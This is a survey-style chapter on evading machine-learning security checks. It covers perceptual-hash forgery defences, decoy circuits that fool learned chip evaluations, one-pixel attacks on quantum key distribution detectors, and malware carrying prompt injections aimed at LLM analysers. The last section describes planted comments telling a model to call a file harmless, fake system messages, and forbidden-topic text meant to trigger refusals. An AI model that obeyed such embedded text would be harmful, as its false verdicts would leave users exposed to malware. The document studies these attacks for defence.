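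Hardening only works if the defender can alter an image before an attacker gets it. A photo agency could do this with its own pictures, but nobody can do it with abuse images, which are usually already circulating when a child safety organisation first sees them. That leaves only smoothing, which failed to stop 43.7% to 94.3% of the white-box attacks on NeuralHash.

Hardening also changes the images. For NeuralHash, the average SSIM between original and hardened images was between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on the collection, which is a larger change by this measure than Struppek and colleagues' forgeries made. DualShield also made NeuralHash worse at recognising innocently edited copies. Trimming a tenth off an image's width and height never prevented a match without the defence, but with it, trimming did so 26.7% of the time and a two-degree rotation did so 14.2% of the time.

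Sun and colleagues checked that unrelated images did not start to match by accident, but they did not test forged matches. The 20% tolerance could make forgery easier, because an attacker needs only 77 of NeuralHash's 96 bits to be correct. The blends that Bhatia and Meng made without access to the network's weights averaged about that many correct bits, so a fair number of them would count as matches under this rule.

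### Hashes with a proof about distance

Cryptographers have tried a different approach, *property-preserving hashing*, which begins with an exact definition of similarity and then builds a hash that provably respects it. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, define two images as similar if the total increase and the total decrease in their colour values are both below set limits. Their hash contains no trained model. It is a polynomial in z:

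h(x) = (1 − a₁z)^x₁ · (1 − a₂z)^x₂ · … · (1 − aₙz)^xₙ, keeping only the terms up to zᵗ

Here xᵢ is the i-th colour value, aᵢ is a random number assigned to that position, t is the sum of the two limits, and all arithmetic is modulo a prime number. To compare two images, the system divides one polynomial by the other, which cancels everything the images have in common. If a colour value is 7 in one image and 5 in the other, only (1 − aᵢz)² remains from that position. When the total difference is small enough, a procedure from error-correcting codes can calculate it from what is left.

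Asghar and colleagues proved that this method never misses a pair of images within the limits, even if the attacker knows all the random numbers. To evade it, an attacker has to change the image by more than the limits allow. Their result for forged matches is weaker. They estimate that a given dissimilar pair of 224 × 224 pixel colour images has a less than one in 2⁵¹ chance of passing as similar, but this assumes that nobody chose the images to cause a match.

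The method is also slow. The researchers divided each image of this size into 1,000 blocks, and each block took 0.0128 seconds to process when the limits allowed a 1% change and up to 0.2641 seconds when they allowed 14%. Comparing one pair of images would therefore take from 13 seconds to more than four minutes unless many processors shared the work, and a photo service would have to compare each upload with an entire database. The proof covers only differences between colour values at the same position. A mirrored or slightly cropped copy can differ from the original at almost every position, so the simplest tricks that worked on NeuralHash would probably work here too.

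## Fooling machine-learning tests of cryptographic hardware

When a laboratory tests a chip, its own customer may have a reason to fool the model, whereas most of the attackers so far have been outsiders trying to get something past a company's model. Masure's *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations* outlines the French certification scheme, in which a developer designs the chip, a laboratory tests it, and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issues the certificate. Rezaeezade (2026) notes in *Strive to Fail* that the manufacturer or a sponsor pays for the tests and that the laboratory has a fixed budget and deadline.

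Germany's security agency, BSI, includes a guide to machine-learning side-channel attacks in its rules for evaluating chips. If a manufacturer can make the evaluator's model fail, a chip that leaks its key may still get a certificate.

### How a laboratory looks for a key

A transistor uses extra power when it switches between 0 and 1, so a chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is handling. Evaluators often assume that power use rises with the number of 1s in a byte, called the byte's *Hamming weight*. In hexadecimal notation, two digits from 0 to F stand for the eight bits of a byte. For example, 6B is 01101011 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 5.

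AES begins by combining each byte p of the message with a byte k of the key using XOR (written ⊕), which gives a 1 wherever the two bytes differ and a 0 wherever they match. It then looks up the result in its fixed table, S:

y = S(p ⊕ k)

Anyone who knows p and finds out y can calculate k. The most powerful tests, *profiling* attacks, use two copies of the chip. The evaluator knows the first copy's key, encrypts many messages on that copy and records its power use each time as a *trace*. The evaluator can then calculate y for every trace and train a model to predict y from the trace.

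The evaluator then records traces from the second chip, and the model assigns a probability to every possible y for each trace. Each of the 256 candidates for k implies a particular y for each trace, so the evaluator adds up the logarithms of those values' probabilities for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total. The right candidate may score only slightly higher on one trace, but the differences add up over thousands of traces. The evaluator repeats this for each key byte, so a 16-byte key requires scoring 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

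The usual measure of success is the *rank* of the correct key byte, which is the number of wrong candidates that score higher. A rank of 0 means the attack found the byte, while blind guessing gives an average rank of about 128.

### Splitting a secret into random shares

Designers often protect chips with *masking*. For each encryption, the chip draws a random byte m, the mask, and handles only two *shares*, y ⊕ m and m, instead of y. Either share alone is a random byte that reveals nothing about y. The table shows the possibilities for a single bit if the chip handles both shares at the same time.

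| Secret bit y | Mask m | Shares (y ⊕ m, m) | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The average number of 1s is the same for both values of y, so averaging many traces doesn't help an attacker. But the number varies only when y is 0, so the attacker has to measure the variance instead, which takes many more traces when the measurements are noisy. For a whole byte, the average is always 8 and the variance is 8 minus the Hamming weight of y.

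### A decoy with a related key

Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Bronchain and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fool a Black Box Machine Learning Based Side-Channel Security Evaluation*, designed a chip that defeats a learned test even though an evaluator who knows the design can easily break it. The chip encrypts every message twice in parallel. A masked circuit uses the real key byte k, while an unprotected decoy uses k ⊕ δ, where δ is a fixed value that differs from one device to the next. The researchers modelled the power use as

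L = HW(S(k ⊕ δ ⊕ p)) + HW(S(k ⊕ p) ⊕ m) + HW(m) + ε

Here HW is the Hamming weight and ε is random noise. The first term comes from the decoy and the next two come from the shares of the masked circuit. For a given message, the decoy can shift the average power use by up to 8 units, but the real key affects only the variance.

The evaluator labels each training trace with the real y. δ is constant on any one device, so the decoy's output is a fixed function of that label. The model can predict the label from the decoy's strong signal, so training does little to make it learn the masked circuit's faint one. Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues call this *cheating labels*. Every label is correct, as in the clean-label poisoning of malware detectors, but the misleading pattern comes from the chip itself rather than from tampering with the training data.

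Suppose δ is 3A on the training device and 51 on the device under test, whose real key byte is 2C. The decoy on the second device uses 2C ⊕ 51 = 7D. In effect, the model has learned that the decoy's key is always the real key XOR 3A, so it concludes that the real key byte is 7D ⊕ 3A = 47. For any key byte k, its answer is

k ⊕ 3A ⊕ 51 = k ⊕ 6B

Extra traces widen the gap between the wrong answer's score and the others. An evaluator who records only the rank of the correct byte would conclude that the chip is safe, but one who looks at all 256 scores would see this gap grow steadily, which should raise suspicion. If the designer used the same δ for every byte of the key, an attacker who guessed the trick could try all 256 possible corrections.

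### Simulated and real measurements

In simulations, the researchers set the noise variance to 10 and trained on 2,000 traces for each of the 256 values of y. They then attacked 20 sets of 30,000 traces, each with a different random key, using a neural network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons and a random forest of 200 decision trees. Both models converged on the predicted wrong key byte. The researchers had chosen the models' settings by testing them on an unmasked design and on a masked design without a decoy, so the models were not simply too weak for masking.

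A statistical attack found the key easily, but it requires the evaluator to know or guess that the real key is in a masked circuit with two shares. On the training device, the evaluator estimates the variance of the power use for each value of y. On the device under test, they subtract the average power use for each message byte p, which removes the decoy's contribution, and square what remains. They choose the key candidate whose predicted variances correlate best with these squares.

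The researchers also built the design on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, and attacked it at two moments in the trace. At the noisier moment, only the informed attack found the key. At the less noisy one, the two models still failed to recover the key fully, but the rank of the correct byte fell noticeably. The decoy hides less when there is less noise because variance is easier to measure, so the trick works best on chips that are already hard to measure.

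### Training on more devices

An evaluator can weaken the trick by training the model on data from several devices. When the training data includes many different values of δ, the decoy no longer has a fixed relationship to the label, and the model learns to ignore it.

| Values of δ in the training data | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| One, different from the test device's | Both models choose the wrong key byte |
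| Ten, not including the test device's | Correct byte has an average rank of about 70 |
| Ten, including the test device's | Both models find the key, with fewer traces than when training on all 256 |
| All 256 | Both models find the key |

Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues do not think that training on all 256 values is too demanding, but they note that a designer could make it more demanding by splitting secrets into more shares. A laboratory that receives finished chips can't choose δ, so it would need many chips to cover most of the values, and ten were not enough even in simulation.

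Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues admit that their examples may look "somewhat artificial", since a designer is unlikely to build a chip just to fool an evaluation. The decoy also takes up space on the chip, and anyone who reads the design would notice a second encryption circuit. The trick might appeal more to someone who wants a certified chip that people who know about the decoy can still break. The researchers have a less sinister case in mind, in which manufacturers design products to pass a black-box test rather than to withstand the best attack. They conclude that certification should never be entirely black-box, whether or not it uses machine learning.

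A more realistic example is an AES implementation, published by ANSSI, that combines masking with a shuffled order of operations. A preliminary test found no sign of leakage in up to 100,000 measurements. In *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, Bronchain and Standaert nevertheless recovered the key by using their knowledge of the code to defeat the protections one at a time. The implementation contained no decoy and had not been designed to mislead anyone.

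### Adversarial noise as protection

Chip designers have also considered using adversarial examples against attackers who train models to steal keys. In *When adversary becomes the guardian*, Picek, Jap and Bhasin (2019) proposed altering a chip's power use so that an attacker's model misclassifies it. They relied on adversarial examples transferring between models, and found that one example could work against a range of classifiers.

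However, an attacker with a copy of the protected chip can train on the altered traces. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks*, tested this by changing one point in each recorded trace so that a trained network misclassified it. A new network trained on the altered traces needed only about 20 of them to find the key, compared with about 100 unaltered ones, so the protection made the attack easier. If the noise always makes a 0 look like a 1 and a 1 look like a 0, a new model only has to learn to swap them.

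Gu and colleagues therefore ran extra instructions on the chip instead, to produce similar noise in every trace. For each of 10,000 traces, they searched for the single change that would fool a network, and found that the best places for these changes clustered around three moments in the first round of AES. They then chose ordinary instructions that use about the right amount of power. Before every encryption, the device recompiles its code and inserts zero, one or two of these instructions at each place. The table shows how many traces each attack needed, including against a version with noise instructions at random places. The attackers trained on traces from the version they were attacking.

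| Attack | No protection | Noise at random places | Noise at chosen places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 340 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| Convolutional network | 300 | 2,650 | over 10,000 |
| Template attack (classical statistics) | 560 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

These apparently strong results may have little to do with adversarial examples. The random number of extra instructions shifts the rest of the trace in time, which is a conventional protection. Noise at random places also stopped two of the three attacks. The chosen places were roughly where power use depended most on the key, so any noise there would have helped. The attackers did not try to realign the traces. Gu and colleagues argue that such processing would not help, but they did not test it. The protected version took about three times as long to run, and a small chip may not be able to recompile its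 code.

Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues object to the whole approach, because they think protection should not depend on which tool the attacker uses. For example, their own decoy stops a neural network but not an attacker who measures the variance. Masking protects more generally, because a single share contains no information about the secret for any tool to find. Adversarial noise may not work against models and statistics that nobody has tried, or against an adaptive attack built with the noise in mind.

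There is also little evidence that adversarial noise works better than older methods. Korpas Kamarianos (2021), in *Adversarial Examples as a defense against Side-Channel Attacks*, added artificial adversarial noise to recorded traces. The noise also hindered attacks that do not train on a copy of the device, and it could serve as an alternative to other kinds of added noise. But it protected no better than countermeasures that vary the timing.

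### When the model is wrong without a decoy

A learned test can also miss a leak that nobody tried to hide. *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (Picek, 2025) reports results from a large search for networks that could attack public traces from a masked AES implementation. The best convolutional network found the key byte from one trace, but only 2.45% of the networks tried in the same setting ever found it. At that rate, an evaluator who picked networks at random would have to try 28 to have an even chance of finding one that works.

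The choice of what to predict matters too. Evaluators often train a model to predict the Hamming weight of y, its exact value or a single bit. Rezaeezade found that on two public data sets, models trained on these targets did not recover the twelfth part of the key, while networks that predicted all eight bits separately did. Rezaeezade argues that if a model fails, the evaluator can say only that this model did not succeed. Trying more models makes the result more convincing, but a fixed budget limits how many a laboratory can try.

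A test can also raise a false alarm. Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues (2026), in *Is it Really Broken?*, re-examined a leading attack on ASCADv2, a public set of power traces from a heavily protected AES implementation. The rank of the correct key had fallen as the attack used more traces, which normally means success. However, the model had only learned which values of the secret byte were more common in the data, and had learned nothing from the traces themselves.

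For example, suppose the value 07 occurs unusually often when the evaluator calculates y with the correct key. A model that ignores the traces and always rates 07 as slightly more likely will give the correct key a higher total than wrong keys, for which the values are more evenly spread. Rousselot and colleagues recommend checking the data for such biases before training, and propose a method of scoring candidates that cancels out whatever the model has learned about how common each value is.

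Simpler methods would make some of these errors easier to spot. Boussam and Calleja Albillos (2025) studied a 2021 attack that used deep learning to recover every bit of a key. They found that conventional statistics could do equally well and were easier to interpret. BSI's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography* states that machine learning generally works best when evaluators combine it with expert knowledge of where a system is likely to leak.

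Evaluators can also try to find out what information a trained network uses. *It's Not Just a Phase* (Karayalçin, Krček and Picek, 2025) studied networks trained on three public sets of traces from masked implementations. On one of them, the network's performance stayed flat, then improved in two sudden jumps. After the first jump, the network could tell high Hamming weights from low ones, and after the second it could also tell odd weights from even ones. A plot of the two main patterns of activity in its first layer showed a grid with about nine levels, matching the nine possible Hamming weights of a byte.

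Each direction of the grid corresponded to one share. When the researchers fixed one direction at the position for a share of zero, the network's output followed the other share, because y ⊕ m equals y when m is zero. This let them estimate the secret masks without knowing any in advance, and then find when the chip leaked each share. A designer can use this information, which a pass-or-fail result does not provide, to fix the leak.

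The method needs a model that already finds the correct key. A model trained on a chip with a decoy finds it on the training device, where δ is the same, so an evaluator could examine the model there. The evaluator would probably see that the model relies on a single unmasked value instead of two shares, although Karayalçin and colleagues did not test their method on such a chip.

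## Fooling the attack detector in quantum key distribution

The machine-learning models proposed for quantum key distribution (QKD) monitor the optical equipment while it is in use. An eavesdropper, conventionally called Eve, would therefore have to fool both the equipment and the model.

### A key from measured light

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key over an optical link that an eavesdropper, Eve, can tamper with. Its security comes from quantum physics rather than a hard mathematical problem. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally disturbs it, so eavesdropping leaves traces. *Discrete-variable* systems detect single photons, while *continuous-variable* systems measure the light wave and work with ordinary telecommunications equipment.

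In a continuous-variable system, Alice draws two random numbers from a bell curve for each pulse and uses them to set the pulse's amplitude and phase. She sends the weak pulse along with a much stronger reference beam. Bob combines the two to measure one of Alice's numbers, chosen at random, with some noise. He tells her which he measured, and they publicly compare some of the results to estimate how much light the fibre lost and how much noise it added. If the noise is low enough, they correct the errors in the remaining data and shorten it to remove anything Eve could know.

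Guo, Yin and Huang (2023), in *One-Pixel Attack for Continuous-Variable Quantum Key Distribution Systems*, simulated a 30-kilometre link of this kind. The variance of Bob's results, which measures how widely they spread, is

V = ηT(A + ε) + 1 + v

The unit is *shot noise*, the unavoidable quantum randomness in measured light. A is the variance of Alice's numbers (10), T is the share of light that gets through the fibre (about 0.25 at the usual loss), η is the detector's efficiency (0.6), and v is the noise of its electronics (0.01). ε is the *excess noise*, which Alice and Bob must attribute to Eve. When ε has its normal value of 0.1, the variance of Bob's measurements is about 2.53. If Eve measures every pulse and sends Bob a replacement, ε rises by 2 and the variance to about 2.83. Alice and Bob notice the extra noise and throw the data away.

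### How hardware attacks hide the noise

The security proofs assume ideal devices, and Eve can exploit the ways real ones differ. Bob has to know the level of shot noise to tell how much of the noise is excess, and some systems calculate that level from the intensity of the reference beam, using an earlier calibration. In a *calibration attack*, Eve exploits this by reshaping the reference pulses, which delays Bob's measurement and makes the true shot noise lower than he assumes.

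Suppose that Eve intercepts and measures every pulse on the simulated link and lowers the true shot noise to 0.76 of the value Bob assumes. The excess noise at his detector shrinks in proportion, to 0.24 of that value. The two add up to 1.00, which Bob takes for ordinary shot noise, so the excess noise appears to be zero.

Guo and colleagues simulated four hardware attacks, each of which affects Bob's measurements differently.

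| Attack | What Eve does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference intensity | Dims the reference beam | Reference intensity and shot noise fall |
| Calibration | Reshapes the reference pulses | Shot noise falls |
| Saturation | Shifts the signal until Bob's detector reaches its limit | Mean and variance change |
| Hybrid | Attacks the reference intensity and adds pulses at other wavelengths | Variance changes, but shot noise looks normal |

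Dedicated monitors can detect such attacks. But each monitor typically covers specific attacks, and Eve's choice is unpredictable, as Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Noise-Resistant Feature-Aware Attack Detection Using Quantum Machine Learning*. Researchers have therefore trained models to recognise several attacks at once, often from four quantities: the mean and variance of Bob's results, the reference intensity and the shot noise.

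These detectors do very well on ordinary test data. Al-Kuwari, Alqrinawi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Enhancing Quantum Key Distribution*, report that an earlier detector from Ding's group distinguished eight kinds of traffic with about 99.96% accuracy. Another, by Jin and colleagues, was trained on data for a 30-kilometre link and stayed above 95% at distances of up to 70 kilometres. But much of the training data in this field comes from simulations, and Al-Kuwari and colleagues found that researchers rarely address attacks on the models themselves. The "noise-resistant" detector that Ding and colleagues proposed in 2026 doesn't address them either, because the noise it resists comes from the quantum processor that runs the model.

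### Changing one number in a hundred

Guo and colleagues trained four networks, adapted from well-known image classifiers, to tell normal traffic from the four attacks. They divided the pulses into blocks of 100,000 and calculated the four quantities for each block. The values from 25 consecutive blocks form a 25-by-4 grid, which the network treats as a 100-pixel image.

The networks labelled 96.8% to 99.0% of the test grids correctly, but these figures may overstate their accuracy. The 75 million simulated pulses for each kind of traffic make only 750 blocks, enough for 30 separate grids, yet the researchers used 750 grids of each kind. Many grids must therefore have shared blocks, and test grids may have overlapped with training grids.

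The *one-pixel attack* comes from image recognition. The fast gradient sign method changes every number in an input slightly, whereas this attack changes very few numbers but can move each of them a long way. It tries to solve

maximise f(x + e), where e changes at most d entries

Here x is the grid, e is the change, and f is the network's confidence in the wrong label the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues tried d = 1 and d = 3 and kept each new value within the normal range for its quantity.

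To find the change, they used *differential evolution*, a search method that needs the network's confidence scores but no gradients. It starts with random candidates, each specifying an entry to change and its new value. To create a new candidate, it takes one candidate and adds half the difference between two others. If three candidates have the values 0.30, 0.80 and 0.40, on a scale from the lowest possible value to the highest, the result is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.50. The method then mixes parts of this new candidate with an existing one and keeps either the mixture or the existing candidate, whichever fools the network better. The search takes smaller steps as the candidates become more alike. Guo and colleagues stopped it after at most 100 rounds.

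### False alarms and missed attacks

They attacked 500 test grids on each network, trying to turn each grid into each of the four wrong labels.

| Result | AllConv | NiN | DenseNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, one entry changed | 26.4% | 52.8% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Any wrong label, three entries changed | 97.4% | 79.2% | 79.6% | 84.6% |
| Normal traffic read as an attack, one entry | 69.1% | 90.7% | 52.6% | 78.4% |
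| Normal traffic read as an attack, three entries | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack read as normal traffic, one entry | 4.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack read as normal traffic, three entries | 21.6% | 17.1% | 7.2% | 14.5% |

The first two rows overstate the danger of the attack because they count a grid as a success even when the network only mistakes one attack for another. The link still raises an alarm in that case, but it may apply the wrong countermeasure. With three changed entries, every attempt to make a grid look like a hybrid attack succeeded on all four networks. On NiN, the attack gave a wrong label to 396 of the 398 grids that were not hybrid attacks, and to none of the 102 that were. Its 79.2% success rate therefore mostly reflects the share of grids that were not hybrid attacks, which was 79.6%.

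Guo and colleagues warn that false alarms could stop the link, a form of denial of service. But if Eve can tamper with the fibre, she can also cut it, or set off a correct alarm by dimming the reference beam, and neither takes any knowledge of machine learning. False alarms from altered data would mainly help her if they were harder to trace or led the operators to stop trusting the detector.

Missed attacks are more serious, because Alice and Bob would then use a key that Eve may know. On average, attempts to make an attack look normal succeeded 1.4% of the time with one changed entry and 15.1% with three. How much this helps Eve depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If it discards only the affected data, she can keep trying and learn something about the parts of the key that pass. If any alarm ends the session, she has to fool the detector every time. With a 15% chance for each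 grid, and assuming the chances are independent, she would get through five grids in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts.

### Could an eavesdropper make these changes?

Guo and colleagues directly edited the recorded values in simulated data. Eve has no access to those values, which Bob's equipment calculates from 100,000 pulses at a time. If she could edit them, she would already have access to the system that processes his raw key, and would probably have easier ways to steal the key.

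Eve would have to make the changes with light, and each change can have side effects, as it can when a malware author edits a program. Shot noise is proportional to the intensity of the reference beam, so if Eve dims the beam for one block, the intensity, shot noise and variance all change together. A three-entry attack could include this combination, but the search allowed any three entries in the grid, including combinations that no beam of light could produce.

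Timing is another obstacle, because the search starts from a complete grid, while Eve has to alter a block as it passes, before the later blocks exist and without knowing exactly what Bob measured in the earlier ones. She also doesn't receive the network's confidence scores. She could train a substitute network and hope that her changes transfer, but Guo and colleagues did not test this. They showed that the networks are fragile, but not that an outsider could exploit this.

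Fu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attack Defense Method for a Continuous-Variable Quantum Key Distribution System*, argue mathematically that quantum devices are vulnerable to adversarial changes. They prove that a small change to the light can change a device's output by at most a small amount, then note that even a small change might flip a classifier's decision. The proof sets an upper limit on the effect of Eve's changes, but it doesn't show that a harmful change exists.

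Mohamed and Al-Kuwari (2026) provide better evidence in *Adversarial Learning Game for Intrusion Detection in Quantum Key Distribution*, although their system is discrete-variable and also simulated. They limited the attacker to changes they considered physically possible. For instance, the attacker can shift photon arrival times by at most 80 to 150 picoseconds and can't shine more light into the photon detectors than a safety limit allows. A search finds the most damaging attack within these limits, the attack detector trains on it, and the process repeats.

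At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector missed about 18% to 24% of the attacks at first and 6% to 9% after five to seven rounds of adversarial training. So even an attacker who respects physical limits can get past a learned detector fairly often. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari also report that the detector preserved 82% to 92% of the normal key rate, compared with 45% to 75% without the detector. The key rate may understate the harm of a missed attack. Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali (2026) note in *From Provable to Practical* that Eve can in principle learn the entire key by blinding the photon detectors with bright light.

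### Cleaning the data before classification

Duan Huang, one of the three researchers behind the one-pixel study, also worked on three defences for continuous-variable systems. Each is meant to remove adversarial changes from the data before the classifier receives it.

*Dictionary Learning Based Scheme for Adversarial Defense in Continuous-Variable Quantum Key Distribution* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that reduces the data to its main patterns, then rebuilds it from a few basic patterns in a "dictionary" learned from clean data. Adversarial changes don't fit these patterns, so rebuilding the data removes much of them. The system raises an alarm if the rebuilt data differs too much from the original.

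*Adversarial Perturbation Elimination with GAN Based Defense in Continuous-Variable Quantum Key Distribution Systems* (Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. One learns to turn attacked data into clean data, while the other learns to distinguish the first network's output from originally clean data. Fu and colleagues approximate the data as a product of two smaller tables of non-negative numbers, which can retain little fine adversarial detail.

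| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning (Li and colleagues) | not given | 0.8% | 80% |
| GAN (Tang and colleagues) | 95.3% | 11.0% | 74.9% |
| Matrix factorisation (Fu and colleagues) | 92.1% | 15.6% | 71.6% |

The first two rows are for DeepFool, an attack that moves an input step by step towards the nearest boundary between two labels until it crosses. Fu and colleagues name two different attacks for their experiment, so it is unclear which one the third row refers to. None of these figures is for the one-pixel attack. The closest test is probably the one of the GAN against JSMA, another attack that concentrates its changes on a few entries. At the highest of three attack strengths, accuracy was 3.5% without the defence and 59.7% with it.

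The dictionary's alarm caught more than 91.5% of the altered inputs for normal traffic and four kinds of attack, but only 53.5% for a fifth kind, which combined several methods. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of unaltered inputs on average. For a security system, an alarm may be more useful than cleaning, since Alice and Bob can discard suspicious data. An accuracy of 80% also doesn't show how many of the errors are attacks classified as normal and how many are merely attacks mistaken for another kind.

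Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali conclude from the GAN and matrix-factorisation results that no single defence exceeds 80% accuracy under attack. That holds for the averages in the table, but the GAN reached 91.5% against a weak version of the fast gradient sign method. Fu and colleagues got accuracies of 78.8% to 79.5% by combining their own method with two image-compression defences, JPEG and ComDefend. Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali mistakenly attribute these figures to a combination of the GAN and matrix factorisation, and infer that both remove much the same disturbances. Nobody has shown how well the GAN and matrix factorisation work together.

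A bigger gap is the lack of tests with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Li and colleagues ran what they call a grey-box test, but the attacker knew only the classifier and did not try to get around the cleaning step. The test also used ordinary photographs instead of data from a quantum link. They argue that their type of defence resists gradient attacks because the gradient through the cleaning step is hard to calculate. Differential evolution needs no gradient, so it could search for changes that survive the cleaning. Fu and colleagues report no adaptive attack either. In 2026, Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali were still recommending adaptive tests, and they listed the lack of standard attack collections and certified robustness as remaining gaps in the field.

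### Simpler checks and better hardware

A fixed rule might resist the one-pixel attack better than a neural network does. During a calibration attack like the one in the earlier example, the shot noise would be about 24% too low in all 25 blocks. An attacker who changed three entries could hide this in at most three blocks, so a rule that raised an alarm whenever any block was more than, say, 5% off would still catch it in the other 22. Guo and colleagues did not compare their networks with such a rule. The rule would not catch the hybrid attack, which keeps the shot noise looking normal, and Mohamed and Al-Kuwari point out that a careful attacker can stay inside any fixed limits.

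Designers can also remove the flaw that the detector is meant to monitor. If Bob generates the reference beam with his own laser, the beam never travels through the fibre, so Eve can't dim or reshape it. This would rule out the reference-intensity and calibration attacks, and the part of the hybrid attack that depends on the reference beam. However, Bob then has to track the phase difference between his laser and Alice's. Researchers have done this over 60 kilometres of fibre and, more recently, 100 kilometres.

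A saturation attack would remain possible, because it works through the signal. *Measurement-device-independent* QKD protects against attacks on the detector by moving it from Bob to a relay. Alice and Bob both send light to the relay, which measures it and announces the results, and the key stays secret even if Eve runs the relay. Such systems are more complex and tend to produce keys more slowly. Simpler measures include filters that block unexpected wavelengths, power monitors, and checks that the detector still responds in proportion to the light. Filters also absorb some of the signal, which reduces the key rate.

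Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali expect most systems in use to combine such hardened equipment with learned detectors, because fully device-independent designs are too slow and complex. They also argue that a detector with about 80% accuracy under attack should never alone decide whether to accept a key. If the detector is an extra check on top of the physical protections, Eve gains nothing by fooling it unless she also has a hardware attack that gets past those protections.

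## Malware that addresses the language model analysing it

A virus scanner rarely reports what a malicious program does, so an analyst often has to work it out. Security companies now use language models for part of this work. In 2023, VirusTotal launched a feature that summarises code in plain language, and Microsoft offers file analysis through its Copilot assistant in Defender.

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malware analyser built on a language model typically works. A whole program is usually too long for a model to read as raw bytes, so an ordinary tool first extracts the parts that seem useful, such as readable text, the names of imported functions, version numbers and dates. The model reads these parts and returns a verdict, often with a confidence score and a written explanation.

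When a language model analyses malware, the malware's author has written much of its input. When Skylight Cyber added a game's text to malware, Cylance's scanner only looked the text up in a table. A language model also interprets the text, so an author can try to influence it with a command, an excuse or a false explanation, which is a form of prompt injection.

### Comments that claim a script is harmless

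*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that between January 2025 and July 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected 84 malware samples, from four families, that contain text addressed to the language model analysing them. Talos looks for such samples with CAIRN, a toolkit for finding and tracking malware that involves AI, presented in *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026).

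The earliest family is FRUITSHELL, a simple PowerShell script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author began it with a two-line comment telling AI models that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. The script contains no code for generating prime numbers. PowerShell ignores comments, so the two lines do nothing unless a language model reads them.

Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None of the nine is a version of FRUITSHELL. They range from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

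The copying suggests that several attackers expect an AI to analyse their files, but it doesn't show that the comment works. In test runs, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. Fetterman says the method takes little effort but is inconsistent. A 35% chance is still attractive when the attacker only has to add two lines of text, unless those lines reveal that the file is malware.

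Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect the method, because the text has to be in plain language for a model to read it. That seems right for a comment with an instruction for an AI not to analyse a file, since such a comment is suspicious in itself, but it is less convincing for text that resembles ordinary product information.

### Forbidden topics and fake errors

When a model refuses to answer, it gives no verdict on the file. Software that blocks only the files the model classifies as malicious will then let that file through.

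ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes an apparent attempt to make language models refuse to analyse malware. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that downloads further malware. The group had added a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. Language models normally decline such requests, so a model might stop before it reached the malicious code. In other recent attacks, the group tried to avoid analysts by checking for the analysis tools IDA and Wireshark.

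In June 2026, attackers used the same trick in Hades, a worm that spread through PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. According to a technical description quoted by the security writer Schneier in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, the worm's JavaScript file opens with a large comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons, followed by the malware. If a scanner gives a model the beginning of the file without marking it as untrusted, the model may refuse, become confused or reach a verdict too early.

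SC Media's *mini shai hulud hades variant affects 23 pypi package versions* quotes researchers at Socket, the security company that reported the comment, as calling it a practical trick against naive systems that rely mainly on a language model. The researchers added that pattern rules, behavioural rules and other conventional methods still work.

StepSecurity, another security company, describes a block of text in Hades that instructs the model to ignore the code below it and report the package as clean. The attackers seem to have tried both to make the model refuse the analysis and to make it return a false verdict.

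Attackers have also tried to fill a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. ESET mentions a JavaScript package whose main file repeats one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in a Mac backdoor. The malware can steal browser data and a copy of the user's password store, and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned cluster of activity.

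The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, a full disk, a lack of memory, repeated failures and security flaws. The attackers surrounded them with markers like those that analysis software uses to separate its instructions from a file's contents. A model that treated the messages as real might abandon the analysis as if its session had broken down.

When SentinelLABS published its report, none of VirusTotal's static engines detected the file. The fake messages are probably not the reason, because they target language models, which most of those engines don't use.

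None of these attempts in the field has been proven to bypass a scanner. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports name no model or product that GuardBreaker has defeated. The security company Zscaler lists AI-based scanning as a layer that Hades "bypassed", but this seems to describe the worm's purpose rather than a measured result. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the method fails, because a company might never find out that its scanner had wrongly cleared a file.

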